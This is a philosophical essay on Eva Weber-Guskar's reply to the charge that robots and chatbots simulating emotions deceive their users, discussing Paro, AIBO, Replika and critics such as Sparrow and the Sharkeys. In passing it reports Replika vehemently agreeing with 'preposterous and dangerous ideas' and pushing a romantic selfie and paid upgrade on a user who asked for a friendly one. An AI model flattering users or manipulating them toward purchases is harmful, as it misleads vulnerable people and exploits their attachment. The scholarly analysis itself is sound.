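# Eva Weber-Guskar on whether AI that simulates emotions deceives its users

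## The charge that machines with simulated feelings deceive people

Companies sell robot pets that appear to sulk when their owners neglect them and chatbots that write affectionate messages. None of these machines feels anything. Since the early 2000s, several writers on robot ethics have argued that such products deceive the people who grow fond of them, and that it is therefore wrong to make them or to give them to lonely people. The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar has analyzed this argument and thinks that much of it fails, at least for healthy adults who know what they have bought.

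Weber-Guskar has been Heisenberg Professor of Ethics and Philosophy of Emotions at Ruhr University Bochum since December 2019, according to the university's *Profile of Professorship*. Her main texts on the subject are the article *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence* (2021), a 2022 chapter on the chatbot Replika, the book *Gefühle der Zukunft* ("Feelings of the Future", 2024), and a 2024 lecture.

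In the article, Weber-Guskar uses the term "emotionalized AI systems" (EAI) for systems designed and trained to elicit emotions in people, to recognize people's emotions and, sometimes, to simulate emotions. A system may recognize emotions with a camera pointed at the face, a microphone that picks up tone of voice, or electrodes that measure sweat on the hand. It simulates them by imitating a facial expression, a voice or a posture. The charge of deception is almost entirely about simulation, because a program that only detects frustration in a driver's face doesn't lead anyone to believe that the program is frustrated too.

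She writes "emotionalized" and avoids "emotional" in order to mark the difference between what these systems can do and what humans can do. An emotional person has emotions. An emotionalized machine has had emotional features added to it, and on Weber-Guskar's account no consciousness or feeling comes with them. So the word already contains a point on which she and her opponents agree. (The subtitle of her book, which came out with the Berlin publisher Ullstein, has the looser "emotionaler KI", emotional AI.)

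### Paro and three ways of being misled

A common example in this debate is Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby seal. The Japanese institute AIST developed it for therapy with elderly people, and Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield describe it in *Granny and the robots* (2012). Paro has sensors for light, touch and posture, and can register whether someone is holding, stroking or hitting it. When petted, it moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. It also makes seal noises, can learn to respond to its name, and "sleeps" at night.

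Suppose a resident of a nursing home strokes Paro every afternoon and says that it is glad to see her. The manufacturer or the staff may have set out to make her believe this. Or she may know quite well that Paro is a machine and keep up the belief anyway, because it comforts her. It is also possible that the fur and the eyes have simply had their effect, and that nobody, herself included, ever meant her to end up with a false belief. These are three different complaints. They put the blame in different places, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing. (She may also hold no false belief at all and be talking as people talk about a character in a story. Much of Weber-Guskar's reply depends on that possibility.)

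### Users who deceive themselves

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made all three complaints in one paper, *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He wrote about AIBO, a Sony robot dog that expressed six "emotions" through its tail, eyes and movements. Sony had sold about 90,000 of them and promoted AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow accepted AIBO as a toy but objected to the proposal, then popular among roboticists and journalists, that robot pets could keep lonely old people company.

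Sparrow begins his argument with real animals. A dog can be a companion because it has experiences of its own, so its owner can share something with it. It also has needs, so its owner can be kind or cruel to it. A robot has neither experiences nor needs. Sparrow grants that a lifelike enough robot might one day evoke the same feelings in its owner as a dog does. But he holds that such feelings are worth having only when the relationship they come from is worth having, and that affection for an object that can give nothing back is sentimentality.

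He then argues that loving a robot pet requires delusion, because we could love it only if we believed that it loved us back and that its frolicking showed real happiness. Owners usually know that they have bought a robot. So if an owner is right when she says she loves hers as she would love a dog, she must hold mistaken beliefs subconsciously.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on that inference, but he offers no psychological evidence for it. He derives the hidden beliefs from his premise that love of this kind requires a belief in being loved. An owner cannot show that she lacks these beliefs by saying she knows it is a machine, because the argument already assumes that she may know this. But if the premise is false, there is no reason left to suppose that the hidden beliefs exist.

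Sparrow objects to such a delusion by appealing to a duty we have to ourselves to see the world accurately. He calls the duty weak, and admits that some self-deception does people good and may even be virtuous. He thinks the duty matters when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. He wavers about the owners themselves. He speaks of "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort", but also thinks it may be over-dramatic to call their happiness unethical rather than "foolish".

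Four years later he returned to the subject with Linda Sparrow, a consultant on aged care. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) is mostly about their concern that cost pressure will lead nursing homes to replace staff with robots, leaving residents with less human contact. The argument about delusion comes late in the paper and differs from his earlier one. The Sparrows now consider it a minor moral failure not to see the world as it is. The greater problem, for them, is that people want to be loved and cared for, and merely believing that they are does not give them this. They borrow Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would supply a convincing illusion of a better life. They say that most of us would refuse to move into it, and that we would be no better off inside even if we were happier.

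So the user, who was foolish in the 2002 argument, is harmed in the 2006 one. The later argument seems better to me because it doesn't require a duty to oneself, but it still requires the false belief. The Sparrows concede in a footnote that a robot might amuse people who have no illusions about it, though they rate that benefit about as highly as an interesting view from the window.

The Sharkeys are often grouped with the Sparrows as making this charge, but in 2012 they only partly did so. *Granny and the robots* lists deception, together with the infantilization of old people, among six ethical concerns about robots in elder care. But the Sharkeys also write that calling robot companions unethical because they depend on deception "oversimplifies the issue". They suggest that an old person may willingly take part in what Coleridge called a suspension of disbelief, and enjoy treating Paro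 as alive while knowing that it is a mechanism.

The Sharkeys add that some of the benefits do not depend on any belief about the robot. When the researchers Wada and Shibata filmed care home residents with Paro, a robot seal, the residents interacted with one another more than before, and their physiological signs of stress went down. Paro can give residents something to talk about whatever they think is going on inside it. The Sharkeys are cautious about the favorable studies of robot pets, since some of them compared the robot with no visit or activity, and a person who sat and chatted might have done more good. They also cite a finding by Sherry Turkle and colleagues that counts against relying on explanation to correct people's beliefs about robots. Children who had met the robots Cog and Kismet at MIT went on seeing them as "sort of alive", and as possible friends, even after researchers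 had shown them the machinery.

### Makers who deceive users

Sparrow is harder on the makers than on the owners. He holds that designers take part in the deception if they copy animal behavior so that people will form attachments based on false beliefs. He asks readers to imagine connecting elderly grandparents to a virtual reality device that convinces them they are going to balls and skiing downhill, while they lie in a drab room with hardly any visitors. He thinks few people would find this permissible, even if the grandparents learned the truth and wanted to stay connected.

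The 2006 paper argues in Kantian terms that anyone who intends to deceive another person, even for the sake of her happiness, treats her as an object to manipulate and fails to respect her as an end in herself. Unlike the objection about harm, this one would apply even to a nurse who cheered up a resident by lying to her about Paro, though Sparrow and Sparrow think the wrong is worse when the deception also does harm.

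Sparrow left open whether the designers of his day intended to deceive users, though he noted that some of the advertising suggested it. Paro's makers probably did not. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, accept that the manufacturers did not want anyone to take it for an actual seal; they wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet. Social roboticists do deliberately exploit anthropomorphism, the human habit of attributing human qualities to things. Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that many of them regard it as a useful tool for smoothing the exchange between people and machines. But a designer, like a puppeteer, can want people to respond to a thing as if it were alive without wanting them to believe that it is. The complaint against makers therefore seems strongest where a company states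 a falsehood, as Sony did about AIBO's "real emotions", and much weaker where it has only given a machine fur and large eyes.

### Deception that nobody intends

Sparrow had noticed this gap. He wrote that if people will foreseeably grieve for their robot pets and hold false beliefs about them, it may be wrong to sell the robots even though nobody intends that result. The Sharkeys' 2020 paper develops this remark into a full position.

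Sharkey and Sharkey are responding to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who argued in 2017 that deception requires the intentional creation of false beliefs. On that definition Paro deceives no one, since it can comfort people without anybody intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that we should consider the person who ends up with the false belief, not the deceiver's intentions. They point to unintentional deception in nature, where the dark form of the peppered moth is hard to see against the bark in polluted areas and the viceroy butterfly has the markings of a species that birds avoid. A more relevant example comes from care homes, which give children's baby dolls to people with dementia. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby and try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

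The moth's coloring has spread because it makes birds overlook the moth, so misleading birds is in a sense its function. The doll's features have no such function, and one could reasonably say that the person who feeds it is mistaken rather than deceived. Paro falls between the two, because nobody aims to create a false belief, but a company has good reason to keep whatever features make people respond. John Danaher narrows the term further in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), arguing that when a robot gives signs of an inner state it lacks, which is often criticized as deception, this is best not classed as deception at all.

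The Sharkeys can use a broad definition of deception because they do not think deception is wrong in itself. Someone who watches a show robot as she would watch a conjuror is not harmed. In their view, deception is wrong when it has bad effects on individuals or society, even if the intentions behind it are kind. They worry that children and frail old people who believe a robot cares for them will turn away from human company, or confide in the robot without knowing who receives what they tell it. Relatives may also visit an old person less because she has a robot seal for company. The Sharkeys also worry that people will overrate what robots understand and put them in charge of classrooms or patients. They acknowledge that the evidence on children is indirect, since no ethics board would approve the decisive experiment.

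They hold that developers, programmers and sellers share the blame for any harmful deception they should have foreseen. They propose banning sensitive uses by default until the maker produces convincing evidence of benefit, as the pharmaceutical industry does with drugs. A milder remedy would be to legally require the robot to keep reminding its user that it is only a machine, but they have little faith in this because people might become attached to it anyway.

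### Whom Weber-Guskar answers

Weber-Guskar's 2021 article discusses one of these texts, the Sparrows' paper on aged care. She reports them as claiming that using a robot like Paro effectively would require deceiving patients about its properties. That is a fair account of their reasoning, although they mention Paro only once, in a remark about soft-skinned toys. She then extends the argument from patients to affective relationships with AI systems in general and sets it out in numbered premises. She does not cite Sparrow's earlier paper on robot dogs, which develops the argument about self-delusion most fully, so she takes that argument from the aged-care paper.

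Weber-Guskar has not rebutted the Sharkeys. She cites *Granny and the robots* only in a list of works on care robots, and does not cite their paper on unintended deception, though the same journal had put it online in November 2020, six months before it accepted her article. In her version of the argument, users are deluded either by others or by themselves. She does not separately consider people whom a machine misleads without anyone intending it. She also leaves aside care settings, including people with dementia, who feature in the Sharkeys' example of the doll. She considers users who are independent and healthy, chose the system for themselves, and also have friends or family.

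## Whether users have to be deceived

Weber-Guskar calls her version of the charge "the argument from self-deception". In paraphrase, it runs:

- P1: A person can have an affective relationship only if she believes that the other side has emotions.
- P2: Emotionalized AI systems can recognize emotions, react to them and simulate them, but they do not have any.
- P3: So a person who has an affective relationship with such a system must be wrong about what it can do. Either other people have deluded her or she has deluded herself.
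- P4: Delusion and self-delusion are morally or ethically wrong.
- C1: So an affective relationship with such a system is wrong.

An affective relationship, in her sense, develops through repeated interaction in which each side learns particular things about the other. A machine "knows" these things in the sense that it has stored them. The relationship also requires attachment, which shows in enjoying the partner's company and being sad when the partner is doing badly. P4 says "morally or ethically" because she distinguishes morality, which covers what people may demand of one another, from ethics, which covers advice on how to live well. A seller who lies to a customer acts immorally, whereas a customer who fools himself may only be living worse than he could. She mentions that Oliver Bendel, who wants such robots to carry warnings, seems to reason along the lines of the argument.

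### Karen, Cheng and Lydia

Weber-Guskar tests the argument on three users adapted from real people and events. Karen loves animals but does not want to keep one in a small city apartment, so she buys a robot dinosaur and calls it Pleo. She "feeds" it with electricity and tells friends about its funny behavior. When a friend's child accidentally breaks it, Karen is very sad. The friend offers to buy a new one, but Karen doesn't want it because she thinks Pleo cannot be replaced the way a broken toaster can.

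Cheng has a job and friends but lives alone. He gets Azuma, a hologram that asks him in the morning how he slept and messages him during the day to say she is looking forward to his return. At first this amuses him, but later, when a technical fault disables Azuma for a few days, he gets very nervous and misses her. Lydia lives in New York and downloads the chatbot Replika during the first wave of the coronavirus pandemic. She still phones her friends and family, but she tells Replika about her anxieties and hopes, and the chats help her out of a low mood that has lasted for weeks.

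Weber-Guskar stipulates that no salesperson has deluded Karen, Cheng or Lydia, that they understand roughly how their products work, and that they know the products have no felt emotions. She also stipulates that they are "completely healthy and sane", which fits a little awkwardly with Lydia's weeks of depression. These stipulations rule out one half of P3, that someone else has misled the users. They don't rule out the other half, self-deception, because a person who deceives herself also knows the truth in some sense. The remaining question is whether the three must be deceiving themselves.

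### Imagining that Azuma is glad

Weber-Guskar's first answer is that Cheng may simply imagine that Azuma likes him or, more exactly, perceive Azuma imaginatively as liking him. She takes this notion from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, and cites *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Social Robots in the Fourth Age* (2013), which Misselhorn wrote with two colleagues, as one of the works that relate it to Paro and nursing.

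In *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids* (2009), Misselhorn tried to explain why people feel empathy with humanlike robots that they know feel nothing. On her account, features such as a face or a way of moving trigger the observer's concept of a human being. This concept affects what the perception feels like, even though the observer is not disposed to judge that the robot is human. Seeing a robot in distress therefore feels somewhat like seeing a person in distress, and that feeling can produce real compassion. Misselhorn's example is Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, where Scottie dresses Judy up as the dead Madeleine. He takes himself to be looking at Judy, but it feels to him like looking at Madeleine and stirs up what he felt for her.

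Weber-Guskar argues that characters in novels and films move us only because we imagine them as real, feeling beings, and that hardly anyone considers this a moral or ethical problem. If Cheng imagines Azuma the same way when they clink glasses, that should not be a problem either.

She then concedes two differences. First, people step out of daily life to read novels and watch films at set times, while Cheng lives with Azuma every day, perhaps for years. Second, a reader cannot change what Anna Karenina does, but Azuma does what Cheng asks, and Replika builds on what Lydia told it last time. This constant exchange draws in the user's own emotions and changes them over time. Weber-Guskar suggests that perhaps nobody can keep up imaginative perception all day, or that some people can, but then it becomes difficult to distinguish from self-deception. She suspects that some people have a talent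 for such complex play and others don't, but leaves this as an empirical question.

In a footnote, she suggests that imagination may work better in short sessions, for example when a patient in a care home has Paro for an hour a day or an hour a week. So the reply is most plausible in care homes, which she otherwise leaves aside. Even there, it applies only to patients who can still tell the game from reality, unlike the residents who gave up their beds to dolls.

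Weber-Guskar could have conceded less if she had used Misselhorn's own account, which distinguishes imaginative perception from pretending. Someone who holds a banana to his ear and talks into it is pretending that it is a telephone, but he does not see it as one. Imaginative perception happens to us when we look at certain things, so Cheng would need no more talent for it than for seeing a face in a rag doll. The account fits Lydia less well, because it is about faces, voices and bodies, and she mostly reads text. It also draws no sharp line between imagining and believing, since Misselhorn says that a concept can be triggered more or less strongly, "all the way up to full application". She thinks that observers of very humanlike robots keep almost applying the concept and failing, which feels eerie, but a well-written message may not feel that way to Lydia.

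### Feelings that lead to action

Another difference from fiction is that Karen seems to act on her feelings. She feeds Pleo, gets annoyed with the child who teases it, and turns down a replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* gives the example of someone who feels strongly about Mercutio's death in *Romeo and Juliet* but does not weep over his body or challenge Tybalt to a duel. Misselhorn likewise describes the imagined state as not leading to action.

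Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's theory of social robots might help here. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), they answer critics including Weber-Guskar, who wrote with a colleague named Blatter. They hold that a social robot depicts a character, much as a puppet does. The robot's movements and speech coincide moment by moment with the character's, so people can interact with the character by interacting with the machine. The audience of this kind of fiction does more than watch. Clark and Fischer also point out that readers do not have to immerse themselves afresh with every sentence, and see no reason why users of robots should. As an example of acting in response to fiction, Clark admits to yelling "Watch out!" at the characters in crime films on television. This deals fairly well with Weber-Guskar's point about interaction, but less well with her point about daily life, since an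 evening's immersion in a film is poor evidence about years of living with a hologram.

Cheng's plans may be a better guide to his attitude than his feelings are. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Uwe Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes a person may have when she says that a chatbot is conscious. In one, imaginative affirmation, she treats the statement as true in her imagination but does not rely on it when deciding what to do, and she may believe it is false. In another, acceptance, she relies on it for practical reasons without judging it true, as scientists do when they use Newtonian mechanics.

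Suppose Cheng leaves a party early because he enjoys his evenings with Azuma. He may well be imagining her feelings. But if he leaves because he feels sorry for her, alone in the apartment, he is planning around her loneliness. It is hard to see what practical reason he could have for merely accepting that she is lonely, so the charge of self-deception starts to look right.

### Ascribing emotions in order to predict

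Weber-Guskar's other argument against P3 uses Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance. Someone takes this stance when they ascribe beliefs, desires and emotions to a system, whether a person or a computer. Dennett thinks we are justified in doing so whenever it is the most successful and efficient way to predict and explain what the system does. Someone who takes the stance stays agnostic about the system's inner workings and need not suppose that it is conscious. On this view, Cheng can say that Azuma is pleased without being mistaken.

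Even if the stance justifies ascribing emotions to Azuma in this minimal sense, a further argument is needed to justify ascribing to Azuma emotions toward Cheng. She does not offer one, and claims only that there are "promising theoretical resources" here.

She does not discuss a further problem, which is that the stance is justified only as long as it gives the best predictions, and with a commercial product it sometimes won't. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), critics of Replika, each used its free version for about two weeks and kept a journal. One of them, whose bot had the status of a friend, accepted its offer of a selfie and chose the "regular" kind over the "romantic". The bot sent a blurred romantic one anyway, with a push to upgrade to the paid version. A user would not have predicted this by ascribing friendly feelings to the bot, but might have by thinking about how the company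 makes money.

### What these replies do to the argument

Weber-Guskar presents both replies as attacks on P3. But P3 contains the word "therefore" and is meant to follow from P1 and P2. If it does follow, she cannot reject it without also rejecting P1 or P2.

The reply from imagination in effect contradicts P1, because Cheng has an affective relationship with Azuma without believing that she has emotions. Weber-Guskar treats P1 as a separate target and challenges it later, on the ground that a good relationship does not need feelings on both sides. It would have been clearer to say from the start that the dispute is about P1. A defender of the charge can answer that if Cheng is only imagining Azuma's feelings, he is only playing at a relationship. The dispute then depends on whether attachments like his count as affective relationships. Weber-Guskar's definition makes it easy to count them,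 since it requires interaction and attachment but places no condition on what the attached person believes.

The intentional stance instead changes what "has emotions" means. Cheng can correctly believe that Azuma has emotions in Dennett's minimal sense, but in that sense P2 is false. If emotions must be felt, P2 is true, but Cheng doesn't believe that Azuma has them. The argument must use one meaning throughout, and critics like the Sparrows clearly have felt emotions in mind. They would say that no one wants a companion whose gladness merely helps to predict its smile. So on the intentional stance, too, Cheng lacks the belief that P1 says he must have.

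### Reacting without believing

P1 is partly a psychological claim, and a good deal of evidence counts against it. Misselhorn describes an experiment in which people had to give electric shocks to a virtual woman when she failed at language tasks. They all knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real, but those who could see and hear her tended to respond in their feelings, behavior and physiology as though she were.

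Monti and colleagues cite decades of research in which people applied social rules to computers without consciously believing that the computers were like humans. The journals they kept about Replika are consistent with this research. All three knew that Replika writes without intent or meaning, but they caught themselves wondering what it intended. One of them fed it "preposterous and dangerous ideas", and it agreed so vehemently that the researcher briefly suspected sarcasm. Another had to make an effort not to write "she". Three academics examining a chatbot are a tiny and unusual sample, but they are close to the kind of user Weber-Guskar stipulates, and knowing how Replika worked did not stop their reactions. Clark and Fischer compare such cases with perceptual illusions. People hear the robot Asimo's voice as coming from its mouth, for example, even if they know that it comes from its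 chest.

Observers can easily mistake such reactions for beliefs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s, thought that its users showed "powerful delusional thinking". His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Beyond humanism* (2024), an article on how people relate to chatbots, questions whether users like her really believed they were talking to a human. Her request is weak evidence that she did, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. However, Weizenbaum also reported that some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it was not human.

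All this helps Weber-Guskar against P1, but it doesn't quite fit her picture of a user at play. A reader can put down a novel, but it is less clear that Lydia can stop feeling listened to if the feeling arises whether she wants it or not. Sparrow might also take these reactions as signs of the subconscious beliefs he attributes to users. Similarly, Peters allows that a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still have an opposing implicit attitude, which could show up as guilt after insulting a chatbot or as an association between chatbots and consciousness in reaction-time tests. But he also notes that studies of whether people think AI is conscious have so far relied entirely on self-reports. So nobody has yet shown that users who deny it have this implicit attitude, and if some do, one could still ask whether a twinge of guilt amounts to a belief.

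### Users who are simply mistaken

P3 leaves out users who make an honest mistake. Peters describes a first-time user who knows little about AI and uses a chatbot that talks very much like a person. We ordinarily infer that other beings are conscious from their behavior, so she concludes that the chatbot is conscious. If she has no evidence against this, and changes her mind once she gets some, Peters sees no fault in how she formed the belief. She can be mistaken in this way without anyone having lied to her, and she is not deceiving herself.

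Such users may be common. Peters cites surveys in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious, though on his own account some may have been imagining this or giving the answer they thought the survey expected.

The omission weakens the argument as Weber-Guskar states it. P4 condemns delusion and self-delusion, and an honest mistake is neither (unless "delusion" covers every false belief, in which case P4 is much too strong). But a critic can easily repair the argument by ignoring who is to blame and saying that it is bad to believe falsely that something cares for you, however you came to believe it. That is close to the Sharkeys' view that deception requires no intent. Weber-Guskar's replies do not answer this version when the user really has the belief, because she stipulates that Karen, Cheng and Lydia all know it is false.

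### Whether self-deception is wrong

Turning to P4, Weber-Guskar argues that even if Cheng does deceive himself, this is at least not bad in the way that deceiving others is. Someone who deceives himself knows the truth in one way but not in another, so he has not lost it altogether, as the victim of a lie has. She adds that anyone but "a total truth-fanatic" might think that a happy self-deception makes for a better life overall than living unhappily with the truth.

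Sparrow could grant much of this, since he calls the duty to see the world accurately weak. The objection Weber-Guskar has to answer is the Sparrows' later argument that merely believing oneself loved does a person no good. She says the opposite but does not argue for it. Which side is right depends on what makes a life go well, and someone who thinks happiness is only part of that will not be persuaded by the remark about truth-fanatics.

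Peters reports a study of Replika in which people who rated the bots as more conscious and humanlike also had a better opinion of the technology, which in turn had good effects on their relationships with family and friends. Other studies found that AI companions eased loneliness. He also lists drawbacks, such as users losing interest in meeting people because a chatbot already met their social needs. But he adds that users may not always have to believe the chatbot is conscious to benefit.

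Weber-Guskar defends self-deception by comparing happy self-deception with unhappy truth, but her reply from imagination was that Cheng can enjoy Azuma's company while knowing exactly what Azuma is. If he can have the enjoyment without the illusion, he has little reason to want the illusion. Her defense is therefore most useful to people who cannot keep up the imaginative play and whose enjoyment the truth would spoil.

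### Coeckelbergh's reply to the charge

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had answered the Sparrows differently nine years earlier. In *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012), he finds three claims in the charge of deception: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not.

He quickly dismisses the claim about intention, because a robot without consciousness has no intentions. Its designers usually want people to communicate with it naturally and accept it, which is not a bad intention. He adds that intentional deception is sometimes harmless, as in children's films with talking bears and rabbits. The example is odd, because the makers of such films, like puppeteers, need not intend to deceive anyone.

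Coeckelbergh asks what critics mean by a "real" emotion. If they mean one that arises in a living body, robots have none, but neither do the animated characters we happily respond to. If they mean one that expresses an inner self, they have to show that humans have such a self, and Coeckelbergh points out that Buddhist and other traditions doubt it.

His answer to the claim about pretending is the most radical. The Sparrows argue that we have a duty to see the world as it is, which assumes a sharp line between reality and appearance. He questions that line using phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to us. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no reason to give the laboratory priority. He also finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell people who get on well with their robots that the experience is an illusion.

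Coeckelbergh and Weber-Guskar both compare robots with fictional characters, but her argument depends on a distinction between what a robot is and how it appears, which he wants to blur. She defends Cheng by saying that he knows what Azuma is and only imagines the rest, and this defense works only if there is a fact about what Azuma is. Her position seems safer. A robot may well appear as a companion in one room and as a machine in another, but whether it misses its owner when she goes out does not depend on the room, and an owner who stays home for its sake has made a mistake. Coeckelbergh does not expect people to give up the distinction soon, and he advises designers who want users to trust their robots to build ones that do not prompt complaints of deception.

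## Affection without believing that the machine feels

If Cheng only imagines that Azuma is fond of him, he doesn't need a false belief, but he does have to keep imagining it. Weber-Guskar's deeper reply is that he doesn't need to imagine it either. She rejects P1, the premise that a person can have an affective relationship only if they believe the other side has emotions, because she thinks affection doesn't require that belief.

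### Two readings of the premise

Weber-Guskar points out that P1 can be read descriptively, as the claim that an affective relationship cannot exist unless the person believes that her partner has emotions, or normatively, as the claim that such a relationship cannot be good without this belief. She chooses the normative reading, and her only stated reason is that it allows her to argue as an ethicist. Presumably she means that psychologists have to find out whether people can become attached without this belief, whereas ethicists can address what makes a relationship good.

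Weber-Guskar does not mention that her choice affects the step to P3, which says that the user must be deluded. That step works only on the descriptive reading. If nobody could be attached to Azuma without believing that she has feelings, then Cheng, who is attached, must believe it. But if only good relationships require the belief, Cheng may lack it and have a poor relationship. That might be sad for him, but he would not be deluded. So on the normative reading, the charge of deception fails even without Weber-Guskar's argument against P1.

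Weber-Guskar suspects that people accept the normative premise because they think feelings in a good relationship should go both ways, a condition she calls emotional mutuality. The objection then becomes that a relationship with a machine cannot be good, because good affective relationships require emotional mutuality and there is none between a person and a machine. This objection depends on whether Azuma feels anything for Cheng, not on what Cheng believes. It is close to the Sparrows' 2006 objection.

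### Infants, parakeets and old cars

Weber-Guskar answers that relationships can be good without being mutual. Parents love an infant who cannot love them back in a comparable way. People are attached to parakeets, although we would hardly say that a parakeet feels affection for its owner. Her 2022 chapter *Reflecting (on) Replika* adds the examples of canaries and hamsters. Their emotional capacities are debatable, but their owners can say a great deal about what they gain from them.

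The obvious objection is that all these creatures probably feel something. An infant does not love its mother as she loves it, but she knows it can feel pain and be comforted. The parakeet's owner very likely thinks that it can be frightened. So the examples show that the feelings on the two sides need not match, but not that one side can have no feelings at all. None of them is a clear case of someone attached to a thing she believes has no feelings, which is the case that matters for the charge of deception.

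Weber-Guskar raises much of this objection herself. A critic might say that the whole point of an affective relationship is that one feeling being cares for another. She replies by defining affection minimally, as valuing something individually and for its own sake. In her view, we can have affection for any partner whose behavior makes us want to spend time with it, and affection "does not necessarily involve the idea" that this partner feels. She thereby also rejects the descriptive reading of P1, which she had set aside at the start.

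Karen's refusal of a replacement dinosaur is a good example of valuing something individually. An even simpler one is the owner of an old car who would not swap it for an identical one, though he doesn't think the car likes him. Weber-Guskar mentions cars only to exclude them, saying that we may have an affective relation to a car but not an affective relationship, because a car does not respond to us individually. Still, the owner's attachment shows that affection doesn't require believing that its object has feelings. Azuma, unlike a car, interacts with its user, but it is hard to see why interaction should produce that belief.

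Her minimal definition is hard to reconcile with her account of attachment, which includes sadness when the partner is doing badly. Azuma cannot do well or badly. Either Cheng has no such emotions, and his affection lacks something that affection usually includes, or he has them and is mistaken about Azuma.

### What an emotion is about

Weber-Guskar addresses this problem by asking what a person's emotions are about. In the philosophy of emotion, the target of an emotion is what it is directed at, and its formal object is the property that makes something an appropriate target for that type of emotion. The formal object of fear is danger. The target of fear may be a wild animal on a safari or a math test at school, and the fear is fitting if the target really threatens the person in some way.

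A user can fittingly be happy because a system smiles or pays a compliment, or because the robot dinosaur Pleo moves its tail when its owner does something, since these things really happen. But it is not fitting to be happy because the system is happy, since it isn't. It is harder for affection to be unfitting, because, as Weber-Guskar notes, sympathy, like love, is so subjective that there are no clear criteria for what deserves it.

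The 2022 chapter applies this to Replika. Weber-Guskar thinks that joy in talking to the chatbot is appropriate, and so is happiness about a joke or a bit of advice that works. Gratitude toward Replika is not appropriate, because we are grateful to someone who is capable of moral action and responsible for what she did, and Replika is neither. Lydia can therefore be glad that the breathing exercise helped her, but she has no reason to be grateful to the program for suggesting it. (She could be grateful to the people who wrote the exercise.)

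In stol.it's *Verliebt in einen Bot*, the psychologist Jessica Szczuka explains that most people would want to thank a system that had helped them, because they are used to thanking people. Someone who types "thanks" out of habit need not feel gratitude or believe anything about the program. But Weber-Guskar also mentions users who try to "teach" Replika as well as they can because they want to give something back. This seems to be more than politeness, and she thinks it a stretch to say that Replika benefits from their efforts.

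In her example of the compliment, Azuma has no opinion of Cheng, whereas a colleague's praise usually pleases us because the colleague thinks well of our work. If Cheng takes that into account, he can still enjoy a nicely turned phrase, or the reminder that he did something well, but this is a smaller pleasure than a compliment normally gives. Similarly, we like smiles largely because we take them to express gladness. So the fitting emotions exist, but some of them may owe their strength to the unfitting ones.

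### A greeting that says "I missed you"

Suppose Cheng comes home after four days with his parents, and Azuma's greeting is "I missed you". He might react in any of these ways:

| Cheng's reaction | What it is about | Does it rest on a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| He finds the greeting charming | The words and the voice | No |
| He is impressed that the system has registered his absence | The information it stored | No |
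| He is glad to have music and some talk in the apartment again | The apartment and the interaction | No |
| He is happy that she missed him | A feeling of Azuma's | Yes, if he means it |
| He feels guilty about leaving her alone | Her loneliness | Yes, if he means it |
| He is grateful that she waited for him | Her loyalty | Yes, if he means it |

The condition "if he means it" is needed because Cheng may only be imagining that she missed him. Or he may feel guilt that he knows to be baseless, as people feel uneasy on a glass floor that they know will hold. The guilt then has no fitting target, but Cheng holds no false belief. So Weber-Guskar's standard is stricter than her reply to the charge of deception requires, because a user can fail it without being deceived.

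Cheng may just feel less alone, a reaction that is harder to classify. Weber-Guskar counts this among the things a system can offer, and describes it as the feeling of being with "someone", in quotation marks. He is right if he feels less alone because something in the room responds to him, but wrong if it is because he believes someone was thinking of him while he was away. He may not be able to tell which of these is the reason.

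The greeting also differs from the movement of Pleo's tail, which can suggest a feeling but makes no statement. "I missed you" is a statement about a feeling, and it is false. Cheng can enjoy how it sounds, but if its meaning pleases him, he is pleased by something untrue. The greeting also gives him a story about the four days in which the hologram had nobody to talk to. Krueger and Roberts (2024) hold in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that people who deal with artificial agents take part in an elaborate make-believe, which includes imagining what the agents do when nobody is looking.

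### The Passau lecture

Krueger and Roberts argue that such encounters are a kind of fiction. By 2024 Weber-Guskar had come to think that this describes only part of what happens. That September she gave a plenary lecture at a conference on practical philosophy in Passau. Ruhr University Bochum's *Talks/ Events* gives the lecture's title as "New emotional relationships?", with a subtitle about illusions, fictions and "alternative emotional repertoires".

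According to the University of Passau's *Philosophical answers to pressing questions*, Weber-Guskar denied that chatbots think or feel, since they only output words according to a calculated statistical fit. She presented several accounts of what goes on between a chatbot and its user. On the fiction account, the two enter a role-playing game like those in theater or film, except that the user can interact with the character. She saw no problem with this in itself but considered the account only partly adequate. The problems begin, she said, when people make a chatbot their constant companion, because reality and fiction then blur and they risk losing touch with reality. To counteract this, she urged them to develop a new kind of emotionality toward the chatbot and to see it as a real conversation partner of a new kind, one without mind or feelings.

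Her doubts about the fiction account went back to the concessions in her 2021 article. In *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023), their reply to Clark and Fischer, she and Blatter observed that some people's emotions toward robots move them to act as non-fictional emotions do, but they still looked for explanations that would preserve Clark and Fischer's theory. In Passau she added a warning about what the fiction may do to the user. Others have since come to a similar view. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) concludes that the fiction account offers insights but does not resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency and delusion.

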